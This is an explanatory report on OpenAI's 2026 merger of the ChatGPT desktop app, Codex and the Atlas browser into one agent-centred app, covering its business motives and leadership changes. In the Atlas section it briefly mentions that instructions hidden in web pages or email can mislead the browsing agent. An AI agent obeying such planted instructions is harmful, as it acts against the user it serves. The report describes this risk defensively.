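# OpenAI's plan to merge ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser into one desktop app

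## The March 2026 plan and the three products it covered

On March 19, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would merge its ChatGPT desktop app, the coding tool Codex and the web browser Atlas into one desktop program, which the company and the press called a "superapp". On July 9, OpenAI released a new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows. It contains Chat, Work (a mode for longer office tasks) and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI discontinued Atlas as a separate product. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* gave August 9 as the target date for closing it, and OpenAI has since put a deprecation notice at the top of the browser's launch announcement.

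### What OpenAI announced

The Wall Street Journal's Berber Jin, who first reported the plan, wrote that OpenAI wanted to simplify the user experience and keep focusing on engineering and business customers, in passages reprinted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is building a desktop ‘superapp’ for macOS*. The Journal also quoted an internal memo from Fidji Simo, then the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications. Simo wrote that the company had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks" (a stack is the layers of software a product runs on), and that this fragmentation had slowed it down and was "making it harder to hit the quality bar we want".

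The memo's complaint about too many apps and stacks is at least as much about engineering as about customers, because only the people who build and maintain the software see the stacks. An OpenAI spokeswoman gave the Journal a similar explanation, saying that one app would let teams work more closely together and let the research division concentrate on improving a single central product.

OpenAI confirmed the plan to Reuters the same day, and a spokesperson supplied a statement on who would do what (Méndez and Dey, 2026, *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience*). Simo then confirmed the Journal's report on X. *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes the post, in which Simo wrote that companies go through phases of exploration and refocusing, and that when new bets start to work, as Codex had, "it's very important to double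 down on them and avoid distractions". Shortly before, Simo had warned against "side quests" at a staff meeting. OpenAI has therefore confirmed that the plan exists, but the text of the memo comes from the Journal's reporting.

Codex, Simo's example, was newer and much smaller than ChatGPT, but the plan gave it the leading part. According to the passages from the Journal in MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026), OpenAI expected to spend the coming months adding features to the Codex app for productivity tasks other than coding, before bringing in ChatGPT and Atlas. OpenAI appeared to keep to that design in July, when people who already had the Codex app received the new ChatGPT app as an ordinary update, while people with the old ChatGPT app had to download the new one.

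Accounts of the division of labor differed. The spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would temporarily oversee the product overhaul and related organizational changes, while Simo would lead the sales team as the company prepared to market the app. The Journal, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), said Simo would oversee the change and also help the sales team, and 9to5Mac named Simo as the leader of the whole effort. The Decoder, summarizing the Journal, said Brockman would handle the overhaul and Simo would handle distribution. The Reuters version is the best supported, since it comes from a company statement on this point. Simo left in July, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

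OpenAI announced the plan without a release date. 9to5Mac guessed from the company's recent urgency that the wait might be short, and it turned out to be sixteen weeks. It was also unclear from the first reports whether the three existing programs would remain available alongside the new one, which mattered to anyone who had just moved bookmarks and passwords into Atlas. Reece was not keen on the merger, finding Codex excellent on its own and Atlas already cluttered.

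The plan also excluded the mobile ChatGPT app, which was to remain unchanged. This exclusion applied only to the merger and did not rule out other updates to the app. When OpenAI introduced the Work mode in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it said the new abilities were available on the web, mobile and desktop. On December 2, MacRumors reported that a redesigned mobile app was gradually reaching paying subscribers.

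### What "agent" and "super-app" mean here

The Journal reported that the new program would center on "agentic" abilities. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, while a chatbot only answers in text. In OpenAI's example from the launch of Atlas, a user has a recipe for a dinner party. A chatbot can give them a shopping list, but an agent can also find a grocery store online, add the ingredients to the cart and order them for delivery. The agent takes one action, such as opening a page or clicking a button, and uses the result to choose the next, until it finishes or needs the user to decide something. Its mistakes can therefore have more serious consequences than a chatbot's, since the user may pay for the wrong groceries.

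The term "super-app" comes from smartphones, and the standard example is WeChat. The Chinese company Tencent launched WeChat in 2011 as a messaging app, then added payments and later "mini programs", small applications from other companies that run inside it. A user can message a friend, pay a restaurant and hail a taxi without opening another app. People return many times a day to send messages, and the payment system gives other businesses a reason to offer their services there.

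Neither of these was central to OpenAI's planned app, which would combine the company's existing products for desktop users. In its March 31 funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) used the word for its own app and promised to unite ChatGPT, Codex, browsing and its other agentic abilities in "one agent-first experience". The company argued that users wanted one system able to "operate across applications, data, and workflows" rather than disconnected tools. WeChat hosts other companies' services within its app, whereas OpenAI's agent was meant to work with the files, websites and programs that a person already used.

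The plan that OpenAI confirmed on March 19 concerned its own three programs, but the company was also pursuing something much closer to the WeChat model. In 2025 it had invited companies such as Spotify and Booking Holdings to build mini apps that run within ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), published eleven days after the merger news, reported that this project was off to a slow start. Interviews with app makers showed that more than 300 integrations existed, but that they were out of view and that hesitant partner companies had limited what the integrations could do. For a few weeks, the business press used "super app" for both OpenAI projects. The two later drew closer together. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* cited a Financial Times report that the redesign would steer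 users toward partner services such as Canva and Booking.com.

### The ChatGPT desktop app

ChatGPT's desktop app was the oldest of them. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 with its GPT-4o model, and BetaNews' *OpenAI launches a ChatGPT app for macOS* (2024) described the release to Mac users before Windows users as unusual. Paying subscribers on the Mac received it first. All other Mac users could install it from June 25, 2024, the date of the OpenAI post reproduced in *ChatGPT macOS app now available* (2024). The Windows version left limited testing on November 14, 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops new features for ChatGPT's desktop apps* (2024).

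The program was mostly the ChatGPT website in its own window. Its main convenience on the Mac was a keyboard shortcut, Option and Space, which opens a small floating box over whatever the user is doing. According to OpenAI's *How to launch the Chat Bar*, the user can type a question there, upload a file, or take a screenshot or photo to share with ChatGPT. The app also had a voice mode from the start.

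Its more ambitious features were for programmers. In November 2024 OpenAI let the Mac app connect to developer tools, including the code editors VS Code and Xcode, so that ChatGPT could see the code a user was working on. By March 2025 it could change that code directly. OpenAI's *Work with Apps on macOS* describes the feature as reading and editing content in coding apps, which Codex would soon do on a larger scale.

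After that the Mac app hardly changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app release notes* list a single entry between March 6, 2025 and July 9, 2026, a technical change to how the app handles security certificates. Release notes are an imperfect measure, since ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers and can improve without any change to the app. Even so, one small entry in sixteen months is very little for the desktop version of the company's best-known product, and it lends some support to Simo's remark about quality.

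It is hard to say how many people used the desktop app. On March 31, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, but these figures include the website and phone apps. OpenAI's announcement gave no separate number for the desktop app.

### The Codex app

OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025, and by early 2026 programmers could use it from the command line, inside their code editors or on the web. OpenAI released a desktop app for the Mac on February 2, 2026 and for Windows on March 4, fifteen days before news of the merger broke.

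OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) calls the program "a command center for agents". OpenAI argued that agents could now work alone for hours or even days, and that the challenge for developers had become directing and checking several of them at once, which ordinary code editors were not designed to support. In the app, each agent has its own thread, and the threads are grouped by project. Two agents can work on the same software without interfering with each other because each gets an isolated copy of the code. When an agent finishes, the user reviews its changes, comments on them and decides whether to keep them.

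Two other features suggested uses beyond programming. "Skills" are bundles of instructions, resources and scripts that teach Codex a particular job, and the first collection included skills for creating and editing PDFs, spreadsheets and text documents. "Automations" run a task on a schedule and leave the results in a queue for the user to review. OpenAI wrote in February that Codex was turning into an agent that "uses code to get work done on your computer", which also roughly describes the later super-app. Nolan (2026) similarly observed in the Fortune article *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* that the more intuitive design could widen Codex's appeal beyond software engineers. But such use was still rare in March, when The Decoder put the share of non-coding tasks at probably a low single-digit percentage.

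To show what the app could do, OpenAI had Codex build a three-dimensional racing game with eight tracks and eight characters. Codex designed the game, programmed it and tested it by playing, using more than seven million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). OpenAI described the game as the product of just one initial prompt, but the model then received many more prompts, drawn at random from a list of ten generic instructions, such as to play the game, find what was missing and add it. The demonstration is good evidence that an agent can keep working on a long task, but weaker evidence that it can tell without prompting when a job needs more work.

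By default, the app's agents could edit files only in the folder or branch where they were working, and they searched the web through stored copies of pages. They had to ask the user before doing anything that needed wider permissions, such as access to the network.

Codex was growing fast. At the February launch, OpenAI said that more than a million developers had used it in the past month. On March 19, the day of the merger news, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, which makes tools for the programming language Python. OpenAI also said that Codex had over two million weekly users, and that since the start of the year user numbers had tripled and usage had grown fivefold. Twelve days later, in its funding announcement, OpenAI gave the same total but said that weekly users were "up 5x in the past three months". Both growth figures for users can be right only if their starting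 points differ a good deal, and the threefold figure is the more cautious one. The counts cover Codex in all its forms, so they do not show how many people had installed the desktop app. They also come from a promotional period, when OpenAI had opened Codex to non-paying users for a limited time and doubled subscribers' usage limits.

Codex had two million users to ChatGPT's 900 million, or about one for every 450. But Codex was growing faster, and OpenAI was rebuilding its desktop software around it.

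### Atlas

Atlas was a full web browser with ChatGPT built in, a replacement for Chrome or Safari. OpenAI launched it on October 21, 2025, for the Mac only. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) promised versions for Windows, iPhone and Android "soon", but Atlas was still Mac-only when the merger news came five months later.

In Atlas, users could ask ChatGPT about the page on the screen without copying anything into a separate window. An optional feature, "browser memories", let ChatGPT retain details from the sites they had visited, so they could ask it to find and summarize all the job postings they had viewed the previous week. Users could view or archive these memories and hide individual sites from ChatGPT. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans also had a preview of an agent mode, in which ChatGPT opened tabs and clicked through websites by itself to do tasks such as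 ordering groceries.

OpenAI restricted this agent because it could act on sites where the user was logged in. It could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other programs or the computer's files. On certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI still warned that instructions hidden in a web page or email could mislead the agent, and that its safeguards would not stop every such attack.

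Neither the launch announcement nor the reports of the merger gave user figures for Atlas. The Decoder, summarizing the Journal, wrote that an agent mode OpenAI launched in 2025, essentially an AI operating a browser, had reportedly lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for. This is an unfavorable sign for Atlas, but an indirect one, since it concerns the agent and not the browser's popularity. OpenAI's wording had also shifted by the end of March. Its funding announcement named ChatGPT and Codex as parts of the coming super-app but promised only "browsing", where earlier reports had mentioned a browser.

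A merger could close a practical gap left by the two agents' default settings. The Atlas agent could work on live websites but could not access files, while the Codex agent could work on files but needed permission to access the network. Someone who wanted figures collected from several websites and entered in a spreadsheet on their own computer needed both agents, and had to move the figures between the two programs by hand.

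## Why OpenAI wanted a single app

OpenAI's executives gave reasons for the merger that mostly concerned the company itself, not the nuisance to users of copying figures between two programs. OpenAI was maintaining several versions of the same software, and a smaller rival was winning business customers. Executives also expected people who used ChatGPT at home to take it to work, and the company lacked the computing power for everything it had started. Some of these reasons better explain why OpenAI dropped products than why it combined others.

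### Several versions of the same software

Simo complained in her memo of too many apps and stacks. Brockman described the duplication more precisely in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. To work as an agent, a language model needs a surrounding program, called a harness, that supplies the files and messages it should read, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. OpenAI had built several harnesses, each "slightly different", and was now reducing them to one. Brockman compared the app that users would see to the tip of an iceberg and called the technical unification below it "much more important".

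Engineers who maintain several harnesses may have to make the same improvement or security fix several times. Codex was a natural harness to keep. Brockman described the Codex app as "two things in one": a general harness that can use tools, and an agent that knows how to write software. Only the agent is specific to programmers. In *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer leading the super-app work, similarly said the job was mostly to turn Codex into a general-purpose agent and then merge it into ChatGPT.

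Current and former employees described a disorganized company to the Journal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. They said that managers moved computing resources between teams at short notice, and that the team behind the video generator Sora was part of the research department although it was responsible for a major consumer product. These accounts fit Simo's complaint, but they are evidence of poor coordination more than of duplicated code, and nobody at OpenAI estimated the time lost to duplication.

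Avoiding duplication is a better reason to have one harness than to have one app, because OpenAI could have kept three programs and run them all on the same harness. This fits Brockman's description of a shared layer that could be "pointed at specific applications in a very thin way", with a small custom interface for finance or law if customers wanted one. He argued for putting everything in one place so that the AI could remember a user's conversations across chat, code and office work.

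### Anthropic's success with business customers

Outside pressure came mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had become popular with programmers, and the company had then released Cowork, an agent for office tasks.

Simo raised the matter at an all-hands meeting, which The Information dated to the week before March 16. The Journal reported on the meeting on March 16, and Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) appeared the same day. Simo told employees that chief executive Sam Altman and chief research officer Mark Chen were deciding which projects to scale back. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Quartz. She called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses.

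Simo also said that the company was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but showed some reluctance about the phrase, adding, "I don't think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense", according to CTech's *Code red*. Altman had reportedly declared a code red three months earlier, in December 2025, when a new version of Google's Gemini model topped the leaderboards, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it "a way of forcing company focus", according to Fortune (2025). New projects seem to have kept coming anyway, as Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* observed.

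Reuters could not verify the Journal's account, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. But CNBC obtained a partial transcript of a company meeting at which Simo made much the same case. She said OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses and would be "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*, which summarized CNBC's report.

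Anthropic's figures show why OpenAI was worried. The table compares the figures Anthropic disclosed when it raised money in February, as reported by Converge Digest, with those in OpenAI's March 31 funding announcement. Anthropic reported "run-rate" revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised in the round | $122 billion | $30 billion |
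| Valuation | $852 billion | $380 billion |
| Revenue | $2 billion a month | $14 billion run rate, or about $1.2 billion a month |
| Business customers | More than 40% of revenue | Over 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year |
| Coding agent | Codex: over 2 million weekly users | Claude Code: $2.5 billion run rate |

Claude Code had been open to the public only since May 2025. Its revenue run rate had more than doubled since the start of 2026, according to Anthropic's statement in ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research*. OpenAI's announcement gave no revenue figure for Codex, so the two coding agents can't be compared on sales.

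Anthropic was still smaller than OpenAI in February, but it was catching up quickly. It later showed investors documents listing revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026, Bloomberg reported in Fortune (2026). That averages about $1.6 billion a month, well above its February rate, so by March Anthropic may have been earning nearly as much as OpenAI. It was probably already ahead among businesses. With OpenAI's total revenue at $2 billion a month, its business customers would have brought in a little over $2.4 billion a quarter. Anthropic would have matched this if just over half of its revenue came from businesses, its main market.

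The independent technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) noted that customer data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, also suggested Anthropic was rapidly taking business customers from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that Ramp's sample was too small, and Evans had already asked whether it was.

Brockman accepted part of the criticism. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had long done well in programming competitions, but that the company had invested less in "that last mile of usability". The models had little exposure to the messy code that real companies have. OpenAI began taking this seriously around mid-2025, and by April 2026 Brockman believed it had caught up. Kantrowitz had also pointed out that Anthropic already offered its chatbot and Claude Code in one app, so the super-app looked partly like an attempt to match a rival's design.

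Competition with Anthropic explains the timing of the merger and the leading role of Codex. The Journal reported the merger only three days after its story about the all-hands meeting. The competition also helps explain the treatment of Atlas, which Tech Brew listed among OpenAI's side quests. By moving browsing into a program built around Codex, OpenAI could keep the useful part of Atlas without running a separate browser business. But a company does not obviously need to put its coding tools in the same app as its chatbot to sell more of them.

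### Using ChatGPT's popularity to reach employers

OpenAI made its public argument for one app in the March 31 announcement, which was addressed largely to investors. It wrote that as models become more capable, "the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability". In other words, a model may be able to do a job, but people will not benefit if they do not know which program to open or cannot connect it to the right files. One app would remove some of these obstacles, so people would use the models more as they improved. OpenAI called this "a distribution and deployment strategy" as well as a way to simplify its products.

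OpenAI also expected people who knew ChatGPT from daily life to adopt it at work. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI said this consumer audience would become "the front door for enterprise usage". In a separate post about its plans for businesses, OpenAI described the super-app as the main place where employees would get things done. A second product, Frontier, would manage all of a company's agents in the background.

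OpenAI had a strong financial reason to want a single app. Only about one in eighteen of its weekly users, or 50 million people, were subscribers. Business customers provided more than 40% of revenue, and OpenAI expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026. A person who uses ChatGPT for free at home becomes much more valuable to OpenAI if their employer pays for them to use an agent all day.

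Some evidence suggested that poor usability was holding people back. Brockman said Codex was hard to use for anyone who was not a software engineer, because setting it up could produce errors that only a developer would recognize. Even so, people who had never programmed were using it to build websites, and a member of OpenAI's communications team had connected it to Slack and email to go through feedback. These examples suggest demand for the agent outside programming, though they come from unusually motivated people, at least one of whom worked at OpenAI.

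The poor reception of OpenAI's 2025 browsing agents, Operator and its successor ChatGPT agent, is weaker evidence that usability is the main obstacle. Users were confused about what the agent was for, which is a usability problem, but Sottiaux also blamed the models and called the attempts "too early". If Sottiaux is right, usability can only have become the main obstacle recently. Brockman dated the change to December 2025, when by his impression, which was not a measurement, new models went from doing roughly 20% of a person's tasks to 80%.

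Evans described a failure in March 2026 that a better app would not have fixed. Evans asked ChatGPT for a calendar-year figure on the US Postal Service. ChatGPT first gave the financial-year number, then an estimate, then wrongly claimed that the press releases did not contain the figure. It found the number only after Evans insisted. The same search had taken Evans five minutes by hand. Evans thought the deeper problem was that language models "fail silently", so a user who does not already know the answer may not notice the mistake. The anecdote shows that reliability still mattered alongside usability, though not how common such errors were.

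The claim that home use leads to work use had less support. OpenAI did not say how many of its business customers had started with employees who used ChatGPT at home, and Anthropic had won large companies without a consumer audience as large as ChatGPT's. Evans also noted that both companies were recruiting consultancies and private equity firms to sell for them, having learned that software almost never spreads through a large company from the bottom up. OpenAI had placed its own engineers with consulting firms, according to Quartz, so it was not relying only on people who used ChatGPT at home to bring it to work.

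Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Tech Brew that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly help bring in business sales. MacStories' *OpenAI Bets Big on Building an Everything App* said the temptation to build an everything app is as old as apps themselves and often ends in failure.

This argument has gaps, but it explains the merger better than the others do because it requires a single visible app. For ChatGPT's users to discover an agent, it has to be in the app they already use. However, a merger limited to the desktop could bring the agent to only some of them.

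### Scarce computing power and a planned share sale

OpenAI did not have enough of the specialized data center chips that run every answer and agent task. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company had prioritized two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. "We are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things," he said.

The most prominent product OpenAI cut was Sora, which it had released as a standalone app in September 2025, with a social feed of AI-made videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On March 24, five days after confirming the merger, OpenAI announced it would close Sora. App and website access was to end on April 26 and developer access on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

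Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026) called the closure the first major step in the refocus. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Sora's heavy use of computing power had left other teams with less. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for Sora, but the investment had not closed and no money had changed hands. People from Disney met with OpenAI on Monday evening to work on a related project, and learned half an hour after the meeting that OpenAI was shutting Sora down.

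Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put Sora's operating costs at about $1 million a day. If that is right, Sora cost about $30 million a month, or 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI could have afforded that, which suggests it cut Sora more to free up chips and researchers' time than to save money.

Brockman also gave a technical reason, saying that Sora's models belonged to a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, so OpenAI had to develop the two separately. OpenAI kept image generation, which was popular in ChatGPT and built on the GPT architecture. The Sora researchers moved to work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

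OpenAI's decisions about video also help to separate its wish for fewer apps from its shortage of chips. A week before the closure, The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, which would have removed one app and kept the feature. OpenAI then decided not to offer video in ChatGPT at all, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Wanting fewer apps would not by itself have required OpenAI to drop the feature.

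Merging the remaining apps, however, does little to save computing power. Answering a question takes about the same computing power in any app, and an agent that works for an hour uses far more than a chatbot that answers once. According to CNBC, Simo said the aim was to turn ChatGPT's users into "high-compute" users. This makes sense for a company short of chips only if those users also pay more, as business customers tend to. The chip shortage explains why OpenAI chose work over entertainment, but not why it wanted chat and coding in the same program.

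OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CNBC's unnamed source. WIRED, quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*, reported that OpenAI's leaders hoped to simplify the company's products before filing for the sale. In June, the Financial Times described the super-app as an overhaul ahead of the sale to help OpenAI compete better with Anthropic and others, according to Goria (2026), *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*.

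Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in the March funding round, but $35 billion of this would come only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That $35 billion is more than a quarter of the whole round. Closing Sora also removed a source of copyright disputes and deepfake complaints, which Axios counted among the benefits ahead of a listing. On the day of the closure, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security work to focus on raising capital and securing data centers, Axios reported, citing The Information.

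A simpler product line is easier to explain to investors, and growing sales to businesses are easier to value than a video app with a shrinking audience. But the evidence that the share sale shaped the merger comes from press reports, not from OpenAI's explanation. The sale was delayed, and by August OpenAI's chief financial officer was telling staff to expect it in 2027 or sooner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*.

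### Evans's objection

Evans doubted that narrowing OpenAI's work would solve its problem. In a March 22 newsletter, Evans listed some of what the company had tried over the previous year, including two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a device designed with Jony Ive, medical research and advertising. OpenAI now planned to concentrate on coding and business productivity, but Evans wrote that "we still don't really know what the right user experience is" and that it was also unclear what advantage OpenAI had over its competitors.

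Evans regarded the leading AI models as commodities that customers could swap for one another. He saw the side projects as experiments to find "something more durable than a commodity model". If so, they were not distractions, and a company that drops them for a single design may choose the wrong one. Altman had earlier compared the approach to "betting on a series of startups", which supports this reading because startup investors expect many of their investments to fail.

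Simo had given a short answer three days earlier, in the post about companies going through phases of exploration and refocusing. Any company in retreat could say this, but there was some evidence that OpenAI had learned from its exploration. Sora had lost much of its audience and the 2025 agent had reportedly lost most of its users, while Codex's weekly users had at least tripled since January. Brockman also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's staff had started using Codex for general office work of their own accord.

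OpenAI continued to experiment. It kept its hardware project, and the Financial Times reported that it planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. With one harness, it could also test a new interface without building another product from scratch. Brockman conceded that the company might miss something by concentrating on the GPT models, but argued that it had to choose.

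This is a fair answer to Evans on user experience, where OpenAI had at least some results to go on, but it is less convincing on lasting advantage. Codex had grown while OpenAI was offering free access and higher limits, and Anthropic already had a similar combination of chat and coding. Anthropic lacked ChatGPT's audience, but that audience had not been enough to make the 2025 agent a success. The case for the super-app depended on the new agent being good enough, and its purpose clear enough, for people to stay.

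## Who led the merger and how it was staged from April to July 2026

Simo, who had argued for a single app in a memo, went on medical leave in early April, about two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the plan. Brockman took over the product work and put the former head of Codex in charge of building the app. OpenAI expanded Codex first and then brought in ChatGPT, following the order reported in March.

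### Simo's leave and the April reshuffle

Simo had joined OpenAI in mid-2025 as CEO of Applications, to make money from its technology. By April 2026 her job had grown and her title had become CEO of AGI deployment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI* that Simo oversaw much of the core business while Altman concentrated on research and computing power. Her projects included the super-app, advertising in ChatGPT and a health product.

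On April 3, Simo told staff that a chronic illness had relapsed and would require several weeks of leave. Brockman would run the product organization in the meantime, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Chief financial officer Sarah Friar, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and strategy head Jason Kwon would share oversight of business and operations. Lightcap gave up the post of chief operating officer to work on "special projects", including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, and Dresser took on most of his old duties.

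The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* listed the super-app among the responsibilities that passed to Brockman. OpenAI had already put him in temporary charge of the product overhaul in March, so the April reshuffle changed less for the app than for the rest of the product organization, which he also took over. Simo's absence left a larger gap on the commercial side, where three people now covered the business alongside their other jobs.

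### The May reorganization

Brockman's temporary role became permanent on May 15. In a memo obtained by WIRED, he wrote that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. He put both products into a single organization with the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. This reorganization went well beyond the March plan for an app combining three desktop programs.

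The new organization had four groups. Sottiaux, who had led Codex, took charge of core product and platform, which served consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT, moved to products for businesses and critical industries. Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice president who had run OpenAI's health products, took over consumer products, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. Vijaye Raji led the fourth group, which covered infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. The information about Raji's group comes from *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* on Particle.news, a news aggregator, and is less certain than the rest.

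Sottiaux, who had run a much smaller product than ChatGPT, now led the group that would build the super-app, while Turley, the former head of ChatGPT, looked after business customers. Turley's move was not obviously a demotion, given how much OpenAI wanted those customers, but it did settle that the super-app would start from the software of Sottiaux's team. The structure also resembled the shared technical layer that Brockman had described in April.

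Brockman kept his responsibility for data centers and other AI infrastructure. The Next Web questioned whether one person could do both jobs, and concluded that OpenAI's board trusted nobody else with them. The conclusion is a guess, but the question was reasonable at a company of OpenAI's size. Now that Brockman had authority over both the products and the supply of chips, he could at least consider them together when deciding which products would get OpenAI's scarce chips.

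OpenAI said at the time that Simo had worked with Brockman on the reorganization and would return.

### Widening Codex

The first big addition to Codex came on April 16, four weeks after the merger news and a month before the reorganization. OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that the agent could now operate the user's computer by clicking and typing on the screen as a person would, an ability called computer use. This matters for office work because an agent can't use many programs any other way. An agent limited to files and code can edit a spreadsheet, but it may be unable to get figures from an old accounting program that doesn't connect to outside software.

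The same update gave Codex a built-in browser, image generation, and a memory for the user's preferences and for what it had learned from earlier actions. Codex could also connect to more everyday tools and take on ongoing or repeated jobs. OpenAI offered the updated app for Mac and Windows. The Windows version of Codex was then six weeks old, and Atlas still had none. Building on Codex therefore gave OpenAI a combined app for both systems without first bringing Atlas to Windows.

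Much of the April update was still for programmers. They could review proposed code changes in the app, view several files and command-line windows at once, and connect to remote machines. OpenAI presented even the browser as a way to work faster on the visible parts of websites, apps and games. A developer could ask the agent to change a web page and see the result without leaving Codex. This was a much narrower use than that of Atlas, which people were meant to browse with all day, but Codex now had its own browser well before OpenAI brought the three products together.

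Some of the additions to Codex duplicated existing OpenAI features. ChatGPT could already make images, and Atlas could already remember what a user had looked at. Although OpenAI was trying to get rid of duplicate software, building similar features into Codex before the merger left less to transfer from the other two programs later.

Programmers were probably also a safer first audience for an agent that could click around a computer, because they were used to checking an agent's work and deciding whether to give it wider permissions. But they were poor stand-ins for the people OpenAI wanted to reach next. Even if the agent worked well for programmers, an accountant might not know what to ask it or notice when it had gone wrong.

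### The June announcement

By early June, OpenAI was saying it would merge Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into a desktop super-app within weeks, as Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks*. OpenAI had addressed its April announcement to developers, and Codex had earlier been a tool only for them. The company now presented Codex as a productivity platform for businesses and added features for companies to serve a growing number of users who did not write software.

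OpenAI had still given no release date when Brockman reorganized the product teams in May. The forecast in Chang's June 8 article was accurate about the timing, as the new app came out a little over four weeks later, on July 9. The forecast was less accurate about Atlas, which OpenAI discontinued as a browser.

At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that a redesign of ChatGPT's website and mobile app was also due within weeks. The changes would steer users toward coding and other features, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. In March OpenAI had said that the merger would not affect the mobile app. By June the merger was part of a wider effort to change ChatGPT on desktop, web and mobile, which makes sense if the aim was to introduce ChatGPT's many users to agents.

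Chat is one of the July app's three parts, so the senior OpenAI employee who told the Financial Times that "chat is dead" overstated the change. Sottiaux more carefully described the goal as a personal agent that could help with everything in a user's life, at home or at work. OpenAI could keep the chat window for that purpose, but it needed to put an agent behind it.

### A coding product as the base

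Sottiaux said in an interview at the Viva Tech conference in Paris that Codex would be the engine of the super-app because it had become very general and was "not specific to code anymore" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*). He wanted one agent that could answer a quick question, plan a complicated trip and book it, or build a custom app to help a user's child learn trigonometry.

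The trigonometry example shows why a coding agent can be a good base for an app that is not about coding. The parent asks for help with a school subject, and the agent writes a small program that provides it, without the parent having to read the code. An agent that can write and run short programs can also do much office work, such as sorting thousands of rows in a spreadsheet or converting a folder of documents. A chatbot without those abilities can only explain how to do these tasks.

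OpenAI could also compare Codex with a recent failure, its 2025 browsing agent Operator. Operator often had to work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, because it made mistakes when it had more freedom to carry out transactions. Sottiaux told Nolan that newer models followed users' intentions more accurately, so they could handle many more tools, understand ambiguous instructions and work with wider permissions. The claim about permissions is the most important because an agent with more access can do more damage when it is wrong. Sottiaux, the executive responsible for the product, made that claim before the combined app was on sale.

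There were good reasons to doubt that a coding team's product would suit everyone. Brockman had admitted in April that people who were not software engineers found Codex hard to set up. Nolan said that business customers have tended to distrust platforms that promise to do everything and to prefer products that fit into their existing systems. Sottiaux replied that the underlying technology was much the same for personal and professional use. In both cases, he said, the job was to connect the right information and tools and then act while keeping risk low.

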